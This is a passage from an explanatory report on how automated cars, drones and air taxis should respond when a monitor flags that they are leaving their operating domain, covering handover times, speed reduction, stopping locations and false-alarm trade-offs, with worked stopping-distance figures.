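A car that first detects standing water at 200 metres can't offer a 10-second handover at this speed. It can still stop by itself, since stopping takes about 148 metres even with a one-second persistence filter. If it first detects the water at 80 metres, it can't stop in time at 4 m/s², even without a filter. A full handover and a stop fit into 200 metres only if the car is travelling at about 60 km/h or less when it detects the water.

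Handovers therefore suit limits that a map or forecast reveals well in advance, such as the end of a motorway or the edge of a storm. A strict monitor helps only if its early flags come from such information. Lowering the threshold on a camera with an 80-metre range produces more flags but doesn't extend the range.

Even 10 seconds may be too short for a person who is asleep or watching a film. Ríos Insua and colleagues therefore also forecast the driver's state from signals such as gaze and blinking. If the driver doesn't respond and the conditions become too dangerous, the car switches to an emergency mode and stops.

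### Slowing down instead of stopping

Yu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SOTIF risk mitigation based on unified ODD monitoring for autonomous vehicles*, propose a response that keeps the vehicle moving. Rain shortens the distance at which a lidar, a laser sensor, can detect objects. Their software finds the speed $v$ at which the car can still stop within that distance, $R$:

$$\frac{(v + \rho a)^2}{2\mu g} + v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2 a = R.$$

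This adds a response time $\rho$ to the stopping-distance formula from the section on range checks. During that time, the car may accelerate at up to $a$. With an invented response time of half a second, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and a friction coefficient of 0.45, a detection range of 100 metres allows a speed of about 96 km/h. If heavier rain cuts the range to 60 metres, the limit falls to about 72 km/h. The software lowers the limit further if the tyres might float on the water.

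Yu and colleagues tested this in simulation. Under this scheme, a false alarm delays the vehicle by a few minutes instead of stopping it, so the monitor can be stricter. But slowing down helps only with dangers that depend on speed. It does little for a car that can't recognise a closed lane, and a car doing 40 km/h on a fast motorway becomes an obstacle itself.

Continuing to drive in a reduced way after a fault also requires more of the vehicle to be working than only carrying out a stop does. Ferreira and Fallahi distinguish between the two and point out that they can need different hardware. A car with a failed forward sensor might still be able to reach the hard shoulder but not to drive for another hour in rain.

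### Where the vehicle stops

Under the EU definition, a minimal risk condition "reduces the risk of a crash" but need not remove it. The remaining risk depends on where the vehicle stops. Fog can take an automated car out of its domain and also make it more dangerous for the car to stop in its lane. A driver approaching at 110 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 124 metres to stop. If visibility is 50 metres, that driver will hit the stopped car unless there is room to swerve.

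An invented comparison shows how this affects the choice of monitor. Suppose that continuing outside the domain leads to a crash once in 1,000 cases, stopping in a motorway lane once in 5,000, and stopping on the hard shoulder once in 50,000. If the small risk of continuing inside the domain is left out, the expected crashes per 100,000 flags are:

| Share of flags that are real | Continue | Stop in lane | Stop on hard shoulder |
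|---|---|---|---|
| 8.7% | 8.7 | 20 | 2 |
| 90% | 90 | 20 | 2 |

With the less reliable flags, stopping in the lane is worse than ignoring the monitor, but stopping on the hard shoulder is better than either. A strict monitor is therefore much easier to justify on a road with safe places to stop. However, nobody knows the risk of continuing in an untested combination. If that risk were one in 100 instead of one in 1,000, even the less reliable flags would justify a stop in the lane.

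Better records of stops would help to settle such numbers. However, SAE International pointed out in April 2026 that the UN draft required no report when a vehicle reached a mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place, or when conflicts with other road users occurred on the way there, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The San Francisco robotaxi that stopped at a flooded junction shows that a completed stop is not necessarily safe.

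Responding to a flag is harder for aircraft, because they can't switch off in midair. A drone with rotors can hover, but this drains its battery, and if strong wind caused the flag, the drone is still in the wind. A fixed-wing aircraft can't hover. An immediate landing transfers some of the risk to anyone below.

The air taxi for which DLR tested its person detector has to climb away and try again if the monitor flags the detector as unreliable during an approach. Suppose the battery allows three approaches and the monitor wrongly rejects 18% of approaches. If the errors were independent, it would wrongly reject all three only 0.6% of the time. But if low sun on the landing pad caused the first rejection, it will probably cause the next two, and the chance of three rejections could be close to 18%. A second landing site with different lighting would then be more useful than enough battery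 for a fourth attempt.
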